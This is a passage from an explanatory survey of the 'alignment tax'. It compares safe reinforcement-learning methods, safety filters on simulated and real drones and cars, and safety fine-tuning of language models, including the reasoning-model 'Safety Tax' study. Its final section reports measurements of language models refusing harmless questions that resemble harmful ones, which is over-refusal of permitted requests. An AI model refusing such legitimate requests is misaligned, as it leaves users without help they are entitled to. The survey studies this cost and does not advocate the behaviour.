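Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and the seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each run lasted 500 million environment steps, each result is the average of ten runs, and the cost limit was 25 per episode. In Point Push, the robot pushes a block to a goal, and in Point Circle, it circles a central point quickly without leaving a bounded area. In Reacher Reach, a two-part arm must touch a target without crossing hazards. Four tasks involve walking or running under a speed limit (Humanoid Velocity), under a low ceiling (Humanoid Height), between hazard zones (Walker Pathway), or with some of a six-legged robot's feet off the ground (Spider Lift).

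The table gives the performance taxes calculated from their scores. For each level, the first column gives PPOLag's tax, and the second gives the lowest tax of any safe method whose average cost was below 25. An asterisk means PPO itself was within the limit.

| Task | Level 1: PPOLag | Level 1: lowest | Level 2: PPOLag | Level 2: lowest | Level 3: PPOLag | Level 3: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
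| Point Goal | 6% | 6% | 44% | −144% | 73% | −118% |
| Point Push | 59% | 0.3% | 80% | 26% | 88% | 18% |
| Point Circle | 29% | 10% | 49% | 31% | 58% | 55% |
| Reacher Reach | 51% | 14% | 67% | 8% | 91% | 39% |
| Humanoid Velocity | 55% | 55% | 73% | 70% | 67% | 65% |
| Humanoid Height | 47%* | 7%* | 52% | 35% | 49% | 29% |
| Walker Pathway | −9%* | −11%* | 35%* | 28%* | 81% | 61% |
| Spider Lift | 8% | 1% | 71% | 20% | 100% | 99% |
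| Median | 38% | 7% | 60% | 27% | 77% | 47% |

PPOLag met the limit in every case except level 1 of Point Circle, where its cost was 25.3.

The safety constraint reduced reward only slightly on level 1 of Point Goal, because a detour around a hazard is short. PPO scored 36.6 with a cost of 100.4, while PPOLag scored 34.3 with a cost of 24.9. On level 1 of Humanoid Velocity, the score fell much further, from 5,376 to 2,443, because the agent earns reward by running fast, which the limit forbids. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compares such results using the percentage fall in cost for each 1% fall in reward. For PPOLag, this ratio is about 12 on Point Goal and 1.8 on Humanoid Velocity. However, the ratio ignores whether the agent met the limit, and it is meaningless when the alignment tax is zero or negative.

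The two columns for each level help separate the sources of the loss. The best permitted policy's reward is at least as high as the best safe agent's, so the gap between the columns is the least that PPOLag loses because of its method. On level 3 of Point Push the gap is 70 percentage points, and most of PPOLag's tax there was avoidable. On Humanoid Velocity the gap is never more than 3 points, which fits the Safety-Gymnasium result that speed limits substantially reduce reward whatever the method.

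On level 3 of Spider Lift, where only the two centre feet may touch the ground freely, PPO scored 15.6 and no agent that stayed within the limit scored above 0.1. The scores don't show whether walking that way within the limit is impossible or the methods failed to find a way to do it.

The lowest taxes are somewhat optimistic because they come from choosing the best method after seeing the results, which favours lucky runs. A developer would have to train several agents to do the same. No method is a safe default. P3O had the best score within the limit in 8 of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other method, but it exceeded the limit in 7.

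Agents scored higher on level 3 of Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height when they trained on the easier levels first, with the same total number of steps. Since the limit had not changed, the improvement is further evidence that some of the loss on hard tasks comes from the method.

### Why some taxes are negative

A negative tax means the baseline fell short of its best possible return. On level 2 of Point Goal, FOCOPS scored 73.3 within the limit and PPO scored 30.0. Nothing prevented PPO from learning the same behaviour as FOCOPS, so it reached at most 41% of the best possible return. If 73.3 replaces 30.0 as the baseline, PPOLag's tax on that level rises from 44% to 77%.

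Level 2 has smaller goals and more hazards than level 1, so scores should fall, and for five of the eight algorithms they did. But for FOCOPS, P3O and PPOSauté they nearly doubled. PPOSauté's cost was 127, so obeying the limit can't explain the increase. These three methods may have learned something the others missed, but a difference in how the researchers set up the runs would produce the same pattern. The −144% shows that an agent can score higher than PPO, but it is weak evidence that constraints help agents learn.

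Safety-Gymnasium reports an even larger negative tax. On its version of Point Push, a Lagrangian method called RCPO earned 5.3 times PPO's reward while staying within the limit. However, RCPO builds on a different unconstrained algorithm from PPO, so the comparison changes both the underlying algorithm and the constraint.

On level 1 of Walker Pathway, PPO's average cost was 15.0, which is under the limit. PPOLag's multiplier starts at zero and stays there while the cost is below the limit, so the two algorithms should have behaved almost identically. PPOLag's tax of −9% is therefore probably noise. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval on this task extends about 30% either way. FOCOPS scored 89% below PPO and CRPO 86% below, which is far too much to be noise. PPO had already found a higher-scoring policy within the limit, so the whole shortfall of FOCOPS and CRPO came from the methods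 themselves.

The same reasoning casts doubt on PPOLag's 47% tax on level 1 of Humanoid Height, where neither PPO nor PPOLag exceeded the limit. Random variation or a difference between the two implementations is a more likely cause than the safety limit.

### One setting can reverse the result

Tomilin and colleagues took their general PPO settings from software tuned for unconstrained walking and running. Changing the update-size setting as described earlier raised PPOLag's score on level 1 of Point Push to 81.2, with a cost of 24.9. PPO had scored 64.5 with the original setting, so PPOLag's tax changes from 59% to −26%. Tomilin and colleagues did not retune PPO, which might also have improved, so neither number is a fair estimate of the tax.

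The other tuning results support the same conclusion. On Reacher Reach, giving PPOLag a stronger incentive to vary its actions raised its score from 38.0 to 117.3, while its cost stayed close to 25. Settings specific to the safety mechanism usually had smaller effects. Much of the apparent alignment tax in these experiments may therefore come from ordinary training settings that are poorly suited to constrained agents.

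Chance also affects the measured tax. P3O averaged 31.4 on Reacher Reach over three runs and 98.6 over ten, with identical settings and the same number of steps. The first average gives a tax of 85%, and the second gives 52%.

### Tighter and looser limits

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOLag with limits of 15 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the score much more than loosening it to 35 raised it.

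If training always finds the best policy, tightening the cost limit loses at least as much reward as loosening it by the same amount gains. Suppose the best score is 60 with a limit of 15 and 100 with a limit of 35. An agent could toss a coin before each episode to choose between the two best policies. Its expected cost would be at most 25 and its expected score 80, so the best score with a limit of 25 is at least 80. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 then loses at least 20 points, and loosening it from 25 to 35 gains at most 20. Each further reduction of the same size takes away at least as much reward as the one before, so the tax measured at one limit is a poor guide to the tax at a stricter one.

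### Learning speed

Final scores do not show how quickly an agent learned or how much harm it did on the way. Tomilin and colleagues measured both over the course of training, from step T₀ to step T₁. Let R(t) and C(t) be the agent's return and cost per episode after t steps, and let R* be the best final return of any safe method on the task:

reward efficiency = 1 / (R*(T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ R(t) dt

cumulative violation = 1 / (d(T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

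Reward efficiency is the average return during training as a fraction of R*. Cumulative violation is the average excess cost as a fraction of the limit. If an agent has a cost of 75 for the first half of training and 20 for the second, with a limit of 25, its average excess is 25 and its cumulative violation is 1.

The comparison covered four methods on level 1. P3O had the highest average reward efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. It also had the most cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle, and on Humanoid Velocity its average excess was larger than the limit itself. This is plausibly because its penalty starts near zero and grows gradually, so P3O behaves much like unconstrained PPO early in training. Those violations are harmless when an agent trains in simulation, but P3O's speed would not justify choosing it for an agent that trains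 among people.

Reward efficiency compares the safe methods with one another, because R* deliberately leaves out PPO, and it mixes learning speed with final performance, so it does not measure a sample-efficiency tax. An agent that jumps straight to half of R* and stays there scores 0.5, the same as one that climbs steadily from zero to R*.

Slow learning may also explain part of the performance taxes in the table. In runs with three repetitions, PPOLag averaged 38.0 on Reacher Reach after 300 million steps and 56.8 after 500 million. It may still have been improving when training stopped, in which case a longer run would have produced a smaller tax.

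Slow learning matters more when an agent trains on a physical robot than in simulation. In CRAX, PPO completes 500 million steps of Reacher Reach in 13 minutes. Each step represents 0.02 seconds of movement, so a physical arm would need 116 days for the same number of steps. A sample-efficiency tax of 50% would add about 7 minutes in simulation and 58 days on the arm.

Parallel simulation can reduce the waiting time further, but it makes the cost limit harder to apply, because the limit covers whole episodes and the system updates the policy after only a few steps in each copy of the task. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, start the copies at different points in the episode, so that each batch covers the whole episode. They report performance similar to that of ordinary training in much less time.

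### Limits of zero

A limit of 25 makes sense for wear or battery use but not for collisions with people. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) sets the limit to zero on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A zero limit leaves no safety margin, and in theory the amount of data required grows without bound as the margin approaches zero.

The usual methods also have practical problems when the cost limit is zero. Cost can't fall below the limit, so a Lagrange multiplier can rise but never come down, and the agent may become permanently over-cautious. CPO spends much of its training on recovery steps, which ignore reward. Wagner and colleagues checked the direction of CPO's updates on two tasks and found that most either did nothing to increase reward or reduced it.

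Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only 75% of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. They proved that, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version still converges to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

They scored each method by the share of episodes with no violation at all and by "safe reward", the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. They also trained CPO with a limit of 15 on four of the tasks, including the two shown here:

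| Method and limit | Car Circle: safe episodes | Car Circle: safe reward | Point Goal: safe episodes | Point Goal: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, limit 15 | 54% | 8.3 | 69% | 0.29 |
| CPO, limit 0 | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 1.6 |

On Car Circle, reducing the limit from 15 to 0 removed 88% of CPO's safe reward. SB-TRPO recovered most of that reward with the same share of safe episodes, so CPO's loss came mainly from its method rather than from requiring zero violations.

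The Point Goal results are less encouraging. CPO's negative score means its agent tended to move away from the goals, since standing still would have earned about zero. SB-TRPO made real progress towards the goals, but nearly a third of its episodes included a violation, about twice CPO's share. Wagner and colleagues did not train an unconstrained agent, so the alignment tax cannot be calculated from their results. None of the 11 methods they compared kept more than 88% of episodes safe on this task, and they recommend adding a separate safeguard when deploying SB-TRPO agents.

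## Experiments with safety filters that override unsafe actions

A safety filter is one such separate safeguard. Agents that train with a filter usually need fewer environment steps than agents without one, and finish with similar returns. Some filters lower returns, mainly because they block safe actions or hide useful information from the learner. Building and running a filter also takes work that learning curves don't show.

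### One control cycle

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, put a filter on a simulated drone, the four-rotor Crazyflie 2.0. The system repeats this cycle 50 times a second:

1. The agent observes the drone's state and proposes an action, which sets the thrust of the four rotors.
2. The filter uses a model of the drone to look for a plan of 20 actions, or 0.4 seconds of flight. The plan must keep the drone within its limits even if the model is slightly wrong, and must end in a state from which a simple backup controller can keep the drone safe.
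3. If a plan beginning with the proposed action exists, the filter passes that action unchanged. Otherwise it picks the plan whose first action is closest to the proposal.
4. The drone carries out only the first action of the plan, and the cycle starts again.

A single calculation covers steps 2 and 3. If a is the proposed action and u₀, …, u₁₉ is the plan, the filter solves:

minimise ‖u₀ − a‖² subject to the limits, the model and the safe final state

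When a safe plan can begin with the action *a*, the minimum is zero and the filter changes nothing. If the calculation finds no plan, a common fallback is to continue with the rest of the previous plan.

### What each type of filter must know

This is a predictive filter. Other types do more of the work before the agent starts to act.

| Type | What the designer must supply | Where most of the computing goes |
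|---|---|---|
| Predictive filter | A model, a bound on its errors, and a safe final set with a backup controller | Planning at every step |
| Control barrier function | A model, and a function that measures the distance from danger | Finding the function |
| Reachability-based filter | A model or simulator, and a definition of failure | Computing the safe set in advance |
| Shield | A model with a finite number of states, and a safety rule in formal logic | Building the shield in advance |

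A control barrier function, h, is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If h is a robot's distance from a wall and α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but at only 1 metre per second from 2 metres away. The check at each step is usually quick, but nobody has a general method for finding h, and moving obstacles make it harder to find.

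A reachability-based filter works backwards from the failure states to find the largest safe set. The exact calculation is impractical for the simulated drone because it has 12 state dimensions. A neural network can approximate the result, but without a guarantee.

A shield can enforce rules about sequences of events, such as waiting at a junction until the light is green. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note that the work of building a shield grows exponentially with the number of states, so shields suit small, discrete problems.

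### Why adding a filter after training hurts

An agent trained without a filter has learned how the world responds to its own actions, and adding a filter changes that response. If the agent's usual route crosses a safety limit, the agent keeps steering out and the filter keeps pushing it back. Engineers call this chattering, and it makes the motion jerky and lowers the agent's reward.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues designed a task that causes it. The drone had to follow a figure-eight in five seconds, but its permitted range of positions was 5% smaller than the full extent of the path. An agent that follows the path perfectly therefore runs into the limit on every lap.

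They made three changes to training:

- **Filtering actions.** The filter corrects the agent's actions during training as well as afterwards.
- **Penalising corrections.** The agent loses reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction, multiplied by a weight.
- **Safe resets.** Before each episode, the filter checks whether a safe plan exists from the random starting state. If none exists, the simulator draws another start.

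The third change matters because a drone can start within its limits and still be unable to avoid crossing them, for example if it is flying fast towards the edge.

### Results in simulation

The researchers trained each configuration five times with PPO and tested the finished agents from 100 safe starting states. The drone earns between 0 and 1 per step for staying close to the path, for a maximum return of 250.

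| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| Penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| All three changes, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| All three changes, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |

Adding the filter to the standard agent after training lowered its return from 222.1 to 200.2, a performance tax of 10%. Some loss was inevitable because the limits blocked part of the path. But an agent trained with the filter achieved a return of 214.1 under the same limits, a tax of only 3.6%. At least 13.9 of the 21.9 points the standard agent lost therefore came from the mismatch between agent and filter.

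A simple penalty for breaking limits recovered 10.1 of those 13.9 points without any filter in training. The remaining gap of 3.8 points is small compared with the standard deviation of returns, which was about 14. The filter made much more difference to violations during training, but it did not eliminate them, because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the limits slightly so that the calculation always had a solution. With the filter on, no finished agent broke a limit in testing.

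Agents trained with filtering and safe resets also passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than the standard agent, a sample-efficiency tax of −60%. They needed 1.8 times fewer steps than the fastest-learning agent with a violation penalty, a tax of −44%. The threshold of 200 probably overstates the filter's advantage, because the standard agent's final return with the filter applied was only just above it.

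Each filtered step took about five times as long to compute, so the filtered agent needed roughly twice as much computing time as the standard agent to reach 200, despite taking fewer steps. This trade-off suits a physical robot better than a fast simulator.

The table also shows that an agent can depend on its filter. With a correction weight of 1, the return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when the researchers switched the filter off. A weight of 10 prevented this drop, but the agent still broke limits without the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports the same problem with a filter based on a control barrier function. Its agents learned quickly and stayed safe during training, but those trained with the filter alone did much worse once it was removed. Agents that also received a safety term in their reward could still reach the goal without the filter.

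### Results on real drones

For the real flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained controllers in a more detailed simulator, then flew each one five times on a Crazyflie with the filter on. The maximum return was 375. The standard controller scored 263.5, a controller trained with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7, and the best controller trained with the filter scored 316.1.

The filter-trained controller beat the standard one by 20% but the penalised one by only 1.4%. The 20% measures how much a developer loses by adding a filter to an agent trained without one. It is not a negative alignment tax, because every drone flew with the filter on and the comparison has no unfiltered baseline.

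The standard controller broke a limit in 47.7% of training steps, compared with 14.3% with the violation penalty and 6.3% with the filter. The filter's rate was far above the 0.22% in the first simulator, partly because the researchers added random disturbances to prepare the controllers for real flight. A rate of 6.3% is too high to train a drone safely near people.

The detailed simulator also ran the drone's internal software, so every step was slow even without the filter. The filter raised the time per step by only 14%, from 14.4 to 16.4 milliseconds. If it saved as many steps there as in the first simulator, training with the filter would take less than half as long as training without it.

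### Two tasks in Safety-Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues used a simulated car to test their theorem that a perfect filter does not lower the best safe return. In their Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point among four pillars inside a square wall. In Circle, it drives as fast as possible along a circle inside a wall. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall counts as a violation.

They trained agents behind two filters, both built on a learned policy for avoiding danger:

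- The value-based filter asks a neural network whether the situation is safe, and hands control to the avoidance policy if it is not.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the avoidance policy. It allows the action only if the car comes almost to a standstill without a violation.

The rollout-based filter can tolerate errors in the learned policy, because a stationary car is safe and the simulation shows whether the car can stop. The value-based filter has no such check, so it is only as reliable as its network.

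The comparison used five random seeds and ended after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The baselines were CPO and ordinary SAC, whose episodes ended at the first violation. Agents with the rollout-based filter had no violations on either task. Those with the value-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline.

On Goal, the two filtered agents and SAC learned at similar speeds and reached similar returns. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned substantially faster than the others and finished with a higher return. CPO was far behind on both tasks at the cut-off. With much longer training, it caught up on Goal, but on Circle it stayed below the agent with the rollout-based filter.

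Oh and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how often an agent encounters danger while learning. On Circle, the reward encourages speed, and a fast car that has not yet learned to steer hits the wall. Each collision ends SAC's episode, while the filtered agent keeps collecting useful experience. On Goal, the direct route often misses the pillars, so the filter has few mistakes to prevent.

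This explanation fits the results, but the tasks are a weak test of how much reward a constraint sacrifices. The circle lies inside the wall, so a skilled driver can collect the full reward without a violation. SAC was also not a fully unconstrained baseline, because it lost all future reward whenever it crashed. The experiments show that a filter can speed up learning when safe behavior also earns high reward, but they do not measure how much reward is lost when the best route is forbidden.

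*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports a similar benefit for a drifting car, another task in which losing control ends the episode. The agent learned faster and earned more reward on average with a predictive filter than without one. At first the filter made large corrections and many episodes still ended early, but the corrections shrank as the agent improved.

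### When filters lower returns

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of dealing with an unsafe action. Replacement swaps it for a safe action that may be unrelated to it. Projection changes it to the nearest safe action, as the drone's filter does. Masking removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses. The researchers tested all three on balancing tasks with a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds.

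Filtered agents generally learned at least as fast as unfiltered ones. But on the quadrotor, with the version of PPO that chooses from a fixed list of actions, most filters lowered the final score. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Method | No penalty | Penalty when the filter acts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | −0.11 | |
| Replacement with a random safe action | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Replacement with a backup controller's action | −0.34 | −0.19 |
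| Projection | −0.34 | −0.24 |
| Masking | −0.25 | |

The unfiltered agent scored −0.11 with no violations in these final tests, so a safe policy can reach that score. The filtered agents' lower scores must therefore come from the filters or the training rather than from the safety requirement. The filtered scores have standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.16, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

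With three other algorithms, the unfiltered quadrotor agents scored between −0.86 and −0.90 and broke the limits about 95% of the time, while every filtered agent scored −0.44 or better. Because those unfiltered agents had failed at the task, the comparison shows that filters can help an algorithm that learns poorly without them, but it doesn't show that they improve one that already learns well.

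*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of projection called action aliasing. Suppose a car can safely steer up to 10 degrees to the right, and the best angle is 5. If the agent proposes 15 degrees or 40, the filter changes the angle to 10. The movement and the reward are the same in both cases, so the agent has no way to learn that 15 is closer to the best angle. It may keep proposing unsafe angles and never discover 5.

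Penalizing corrections restores the missing signal. With a penalty of 0.01 times the squared correction, the agent loses 9 points of reward for proposing 40 degrees and 0.25 for proposing 15, so it learns to steer less sharply. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used the same remedy on the drone.

The penalty can also do harm. Markgraf and colleagues tested it with A2C, another standard algorithm. On a pendulum task, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the average return from −177 to −25. On a navigation task, the same weight lowered it from −19 to −41, and the filter intervened more often than without the penalty. A balanced pendulum is both safe and well rewarded, so the penalty and the reward encourage the same behavior. In the navigation task, the penalty works against the reward because an obstacle always stands between the start and the goal, and the best route passes close to it.

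Markgraf and colleagues prove that their two ways of connecting a projection filter to the learner have the same best achievable return, so the differences they found come from the learning method. Because they did not report returns for unfiltered agents, their scores do not measure the alignment tax.

Projection can also restrict an agent's later choices. Krasowski and colleagues found that an action on the edge of the safe set often leaves few safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the agent may have almost no choice left. Random replacement tends to avoid this and makes the agent try a wider range of safe actions, which may be why it did best on average.

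After a correction, the learner can record either the action it proposed or the one the system carried out, and this choice affects performance. PPO assumes that its data come from its current policy, and recording the executed action violates that assumption. In the quadrotor test with random replacement, switching from the proposed action to the executed one lowered the score from −0.13 to −0.42, with no other change.

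Learned filters can also be too cautious. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter alongside the agent, with a term in the training objective that discourages unnecessary changes to actions. When the researchers removed that term on a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, the filter still worked but became more restrictive, and the agent performed worse. A filter can therefore pass a safety test and still reduce performance unnecessarily, as the over-cautious filter did in the grid example.

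### Costs that learning curves omit

Learning curves don't show the work of building the filter, which happens before training starts. For the predictive filter, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had to obtain a model of the drone, measure its errors and tune a backup controller by hand. The largest model error was 0.0205 in the first simulator and 0.1267 on the real drone. Because the real drone's errors included many outliers, the researchers set the error bound at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations. A larger bound would have made the filter more cautious, but with this one the guarantee doesn't cover the worst measured errors.

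Learned filters replace some of this engineering with training. Oh and colleagues trained their avoidance policy for 2 million steps, 20 times as long as the Goal comparison and 13 times as long as the Circle comparison. Their count of zero violations covers only the later training of the task agent. They also needed further runs to test several thresholds for the value-based filter on each task and choose the one with the best combination of return and safety.

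A developer can reuse a filter for many tasks, as long as the robot, its surroundings and the definition of failure do not change. On Circle, training the filter took 2 million steps, while training for the task took 150,000. Even if the filter made task training unnecessary, it would have to serve at least 14 such tasks to save as many steps as its own training took. This calculation leaves out the value of avoided crashes, which may be the main reason to build a filter.

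The filter must then run for as long as the system operates. At 50 cycles a second, the drone's filter has 20 milliseconds to find a plan, and a larger robot or a longer planning horizon makes the calculation harder. Markgraf and colleagues compared keeping a projection filter outside the policy with building it into the policy, which lets the learner calculate how each correction depends on the proposed action. Building it in took 3 to 12 times as much computing time in training. With suitable adjustments, the built-in version matched or beat the external one on all four of their tasks.

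Krasowski and colleagues point out that a filter's safety guarantee holds only if the sensors measure the system's state within known error bounds, so engineers must verify the perception system too. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tracked their real drone with a motion capture system, which a drone flying outdoors would not have.

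## Experiments measuring what safety training costs language models

A language model that declines every harmful request could in principle still solve every maths problem it solved before, because maths tests contain no harmful requests. Declining them should therefore barely affect its score on such a test, and any accuracy it loses comes from the training method. Measured losses range from nothing to about half of a model's accuracy, depending largely on what the safety examples look like and what else the model trains on at the same time.

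### Early measurements

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested a very mild intervention at the AI developer Anthropic. They put a fixed prompt of 14 imaginary conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before every question. The prompt lowered small models' scores on two programming tests but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a language prediction test, models of every size scored slightly lower with the prompt, but this drop is hard to interpret because changes to the test's formatting affected scores much more. None of the 14 conversations included a refusal, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions could still reduce performance.

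*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, did find substantial losses. The researchers trained GPT-3 on demonstrations and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model method described earlier. The 175-billion-parameter model became worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension and translation. In another version, they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, which restored most of the lost ability.

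The scores below are for prompts with worked examples. The last two columns give the performance tax remaining after the repair, first for those prompts and then for prompts without worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text | Remaining tax | Remaining tax, no worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | −0.3% | 7% |
| DROP (reading and reasoning) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 5% | 45% |
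| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 8% | 12% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | −4% | −3% |

The size of the alignment tax on DROP depends almost entirely on the prompt. The repaired model could still do most of the task when worked examples showed what kind of answer to give. DROP scores answers by their overlap with a very short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points even when it is right.

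These losses also came from teaching a model to do what users ask, not from safety training in the narrow sense. Ouyang and colleagues told the people who supplied the training data to put helpfulness first, and the finished model usually follows harmful instructions. The training also benefited users, who preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used RLHF to train models of up to 52 billion parameters to be harmless as well as helpful. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two responses. Across seven standard tests, the small models scored much lower after this training. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt had no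 worked examples, and about the same when it did, so the comparison with worked examples shows neither an alignment tax nor a gain for the large models. That comparison is probably fairer, because worked examples show a raw pretrained model what kind of answer the test requires, which RLHF teaches anyway.

Bai and colleagues point out that most of the conversations came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data resembled the large models' own writing. This may have helped the large models. The baseline also had no helpfulness training, so the comparison mixes the effects of training for helpfulness and for harmlessness. A side experiment on reward models comes closer to separating them. Multiplying the weight on harmlessness by ten lowered accuracy at judging helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model.

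It isn't clear why OpenAI's largest model lost ability without the pretraining text when Anthropic's did not. The choice of tests can't be the whole explanation, because both teams used HellaSwag and got opposite results. Researchers call losses like those in InstructGPT "forgetting". Lin and colleagues later took up the problem in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024). *Who Pays More for Safety?* cites it among several papers on improving the balance between safety and usefulness.

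### A reasoning model that lost half its accuracy

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported the largest losses in *Safety Tax*, a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reasoning training had made the model much better at maths and science, but had also raised its share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

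Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the set five times. They tried two sets of examples:

- **DirectRefusal** gives the same one-sentence chain of thought every time, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.
- **SafeChain**, a dataset from another team, has long chains of thought that differ from question to question.

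They measured accuracy on AIME24 (competition maths), MATH500 (also maths) and GPQA (multiple-choice questions that need PhD-level knowledge). To measure safety, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and used a classifier to count the harmful answers.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
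| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

The average performance tax was 49% with DirectRefusal and 11% with SafeChain. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model less accurate than the Qwen model it came from, so the safety training more than cancelled the benefit of the reasoning training. On GPQA, the model lost 69% of its margin over guessing.

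The fine-tuning took little computing, lasting ten minutes on eight processors for DirectRefusal and about fifteen for SafeChain. Safety training can evidently impose a very large performance tax even when its development tax is very small.

Two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B, each lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, DeepSeek32B lost only one point, or two questions if the test had 198, as the scores imply. But its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost eight points with SafeChain and became no safer, with 29.5% harmful answers before and 30.5% after.

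Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. Their LIMO32B result undermines the idea that models lose accuracy in exchange for safety, because that model lost accuracy without becoming safer. The study covers three models, two datasets and one training method, so it shows that safety training added afterwards can seriously reduce accuracy, but not that it necessarily does.

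### The dispute over SafeChain

Jiang, Xu and colleagues, who created SafeChain, had found a more favorable result earlier in 2025. According to Huang and colleagues, training on SafeChain made models safer and also raised their scores on some reasoning tests.

The most likely explanation is how closely the examples matched the model's own writing. SafeChain's chains of thought came from a 70-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek32B, the model that lost only one point. Huang and colleagues suggest that examples close to a model's own way of writing do less damage. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this. Rewriting existing safety examples to resemble the target model's own output made average reasoning accuracy 30.2% better than ordinary fine-tuning on DirectRefusal did, and the models stayed about as safe. Accuracy fell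 further the more the examples differed from what the model would have written. If Jiang and colleagues trained close relatives of the model that wrote their data, a small gain would not be surprising.

The amount and mixture of data could also matter. Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 of SafeChain's examples, all of them plain harmful questions. The model trained on these five times and saw no ordinary questions. That may be far more data than is needed to teach refusal, since ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals in the 2026 study.

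Chance probably contributed too. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% with SafeChain is a difference of three problems, which account for almost half of the 7.1-point drop in the average. The other two scores also fell, and chance is unlikely to explain all of that, but a change of a few points on tests this small is weak evidence either way. To settle the dispute, someone would have to train the same model with both recipes and score it on the same tests.

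### Helpfulness in different languages

Maths tests miss a loss of helpfulness that users might notice first, because few maths problems resemble requests a model would refuse. *Who Pays More for Safety?* tests for this loss by comparing four released models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, with versions that had refusal removed. Both versions of each model answered harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which answer was more helpful. The loss is measured as the percentage of comparisons won by the version with refusal removed.

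The questions came from three test sets, in English and translated into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, the alignment tax was clearly higher in the other languages than in English. The differences were smaller for Llama 3.3.

Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern. Its alignment tax was 57.4% in English and averaged 47.9% in four other languages. Safeguards that rarely act impose little tax, and Qwen3's safety training also protected speakers of those four languages less, so the lower tax is not good news for them.

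The authors then trained two of their own models from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Both learned from the same 60,000 general examples in six languages. One also received 20,000 more general examples, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. This comes close to the ideal baseline described earlier. The alignment tax was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages, which confirms the reversed pattern for Qwen3.

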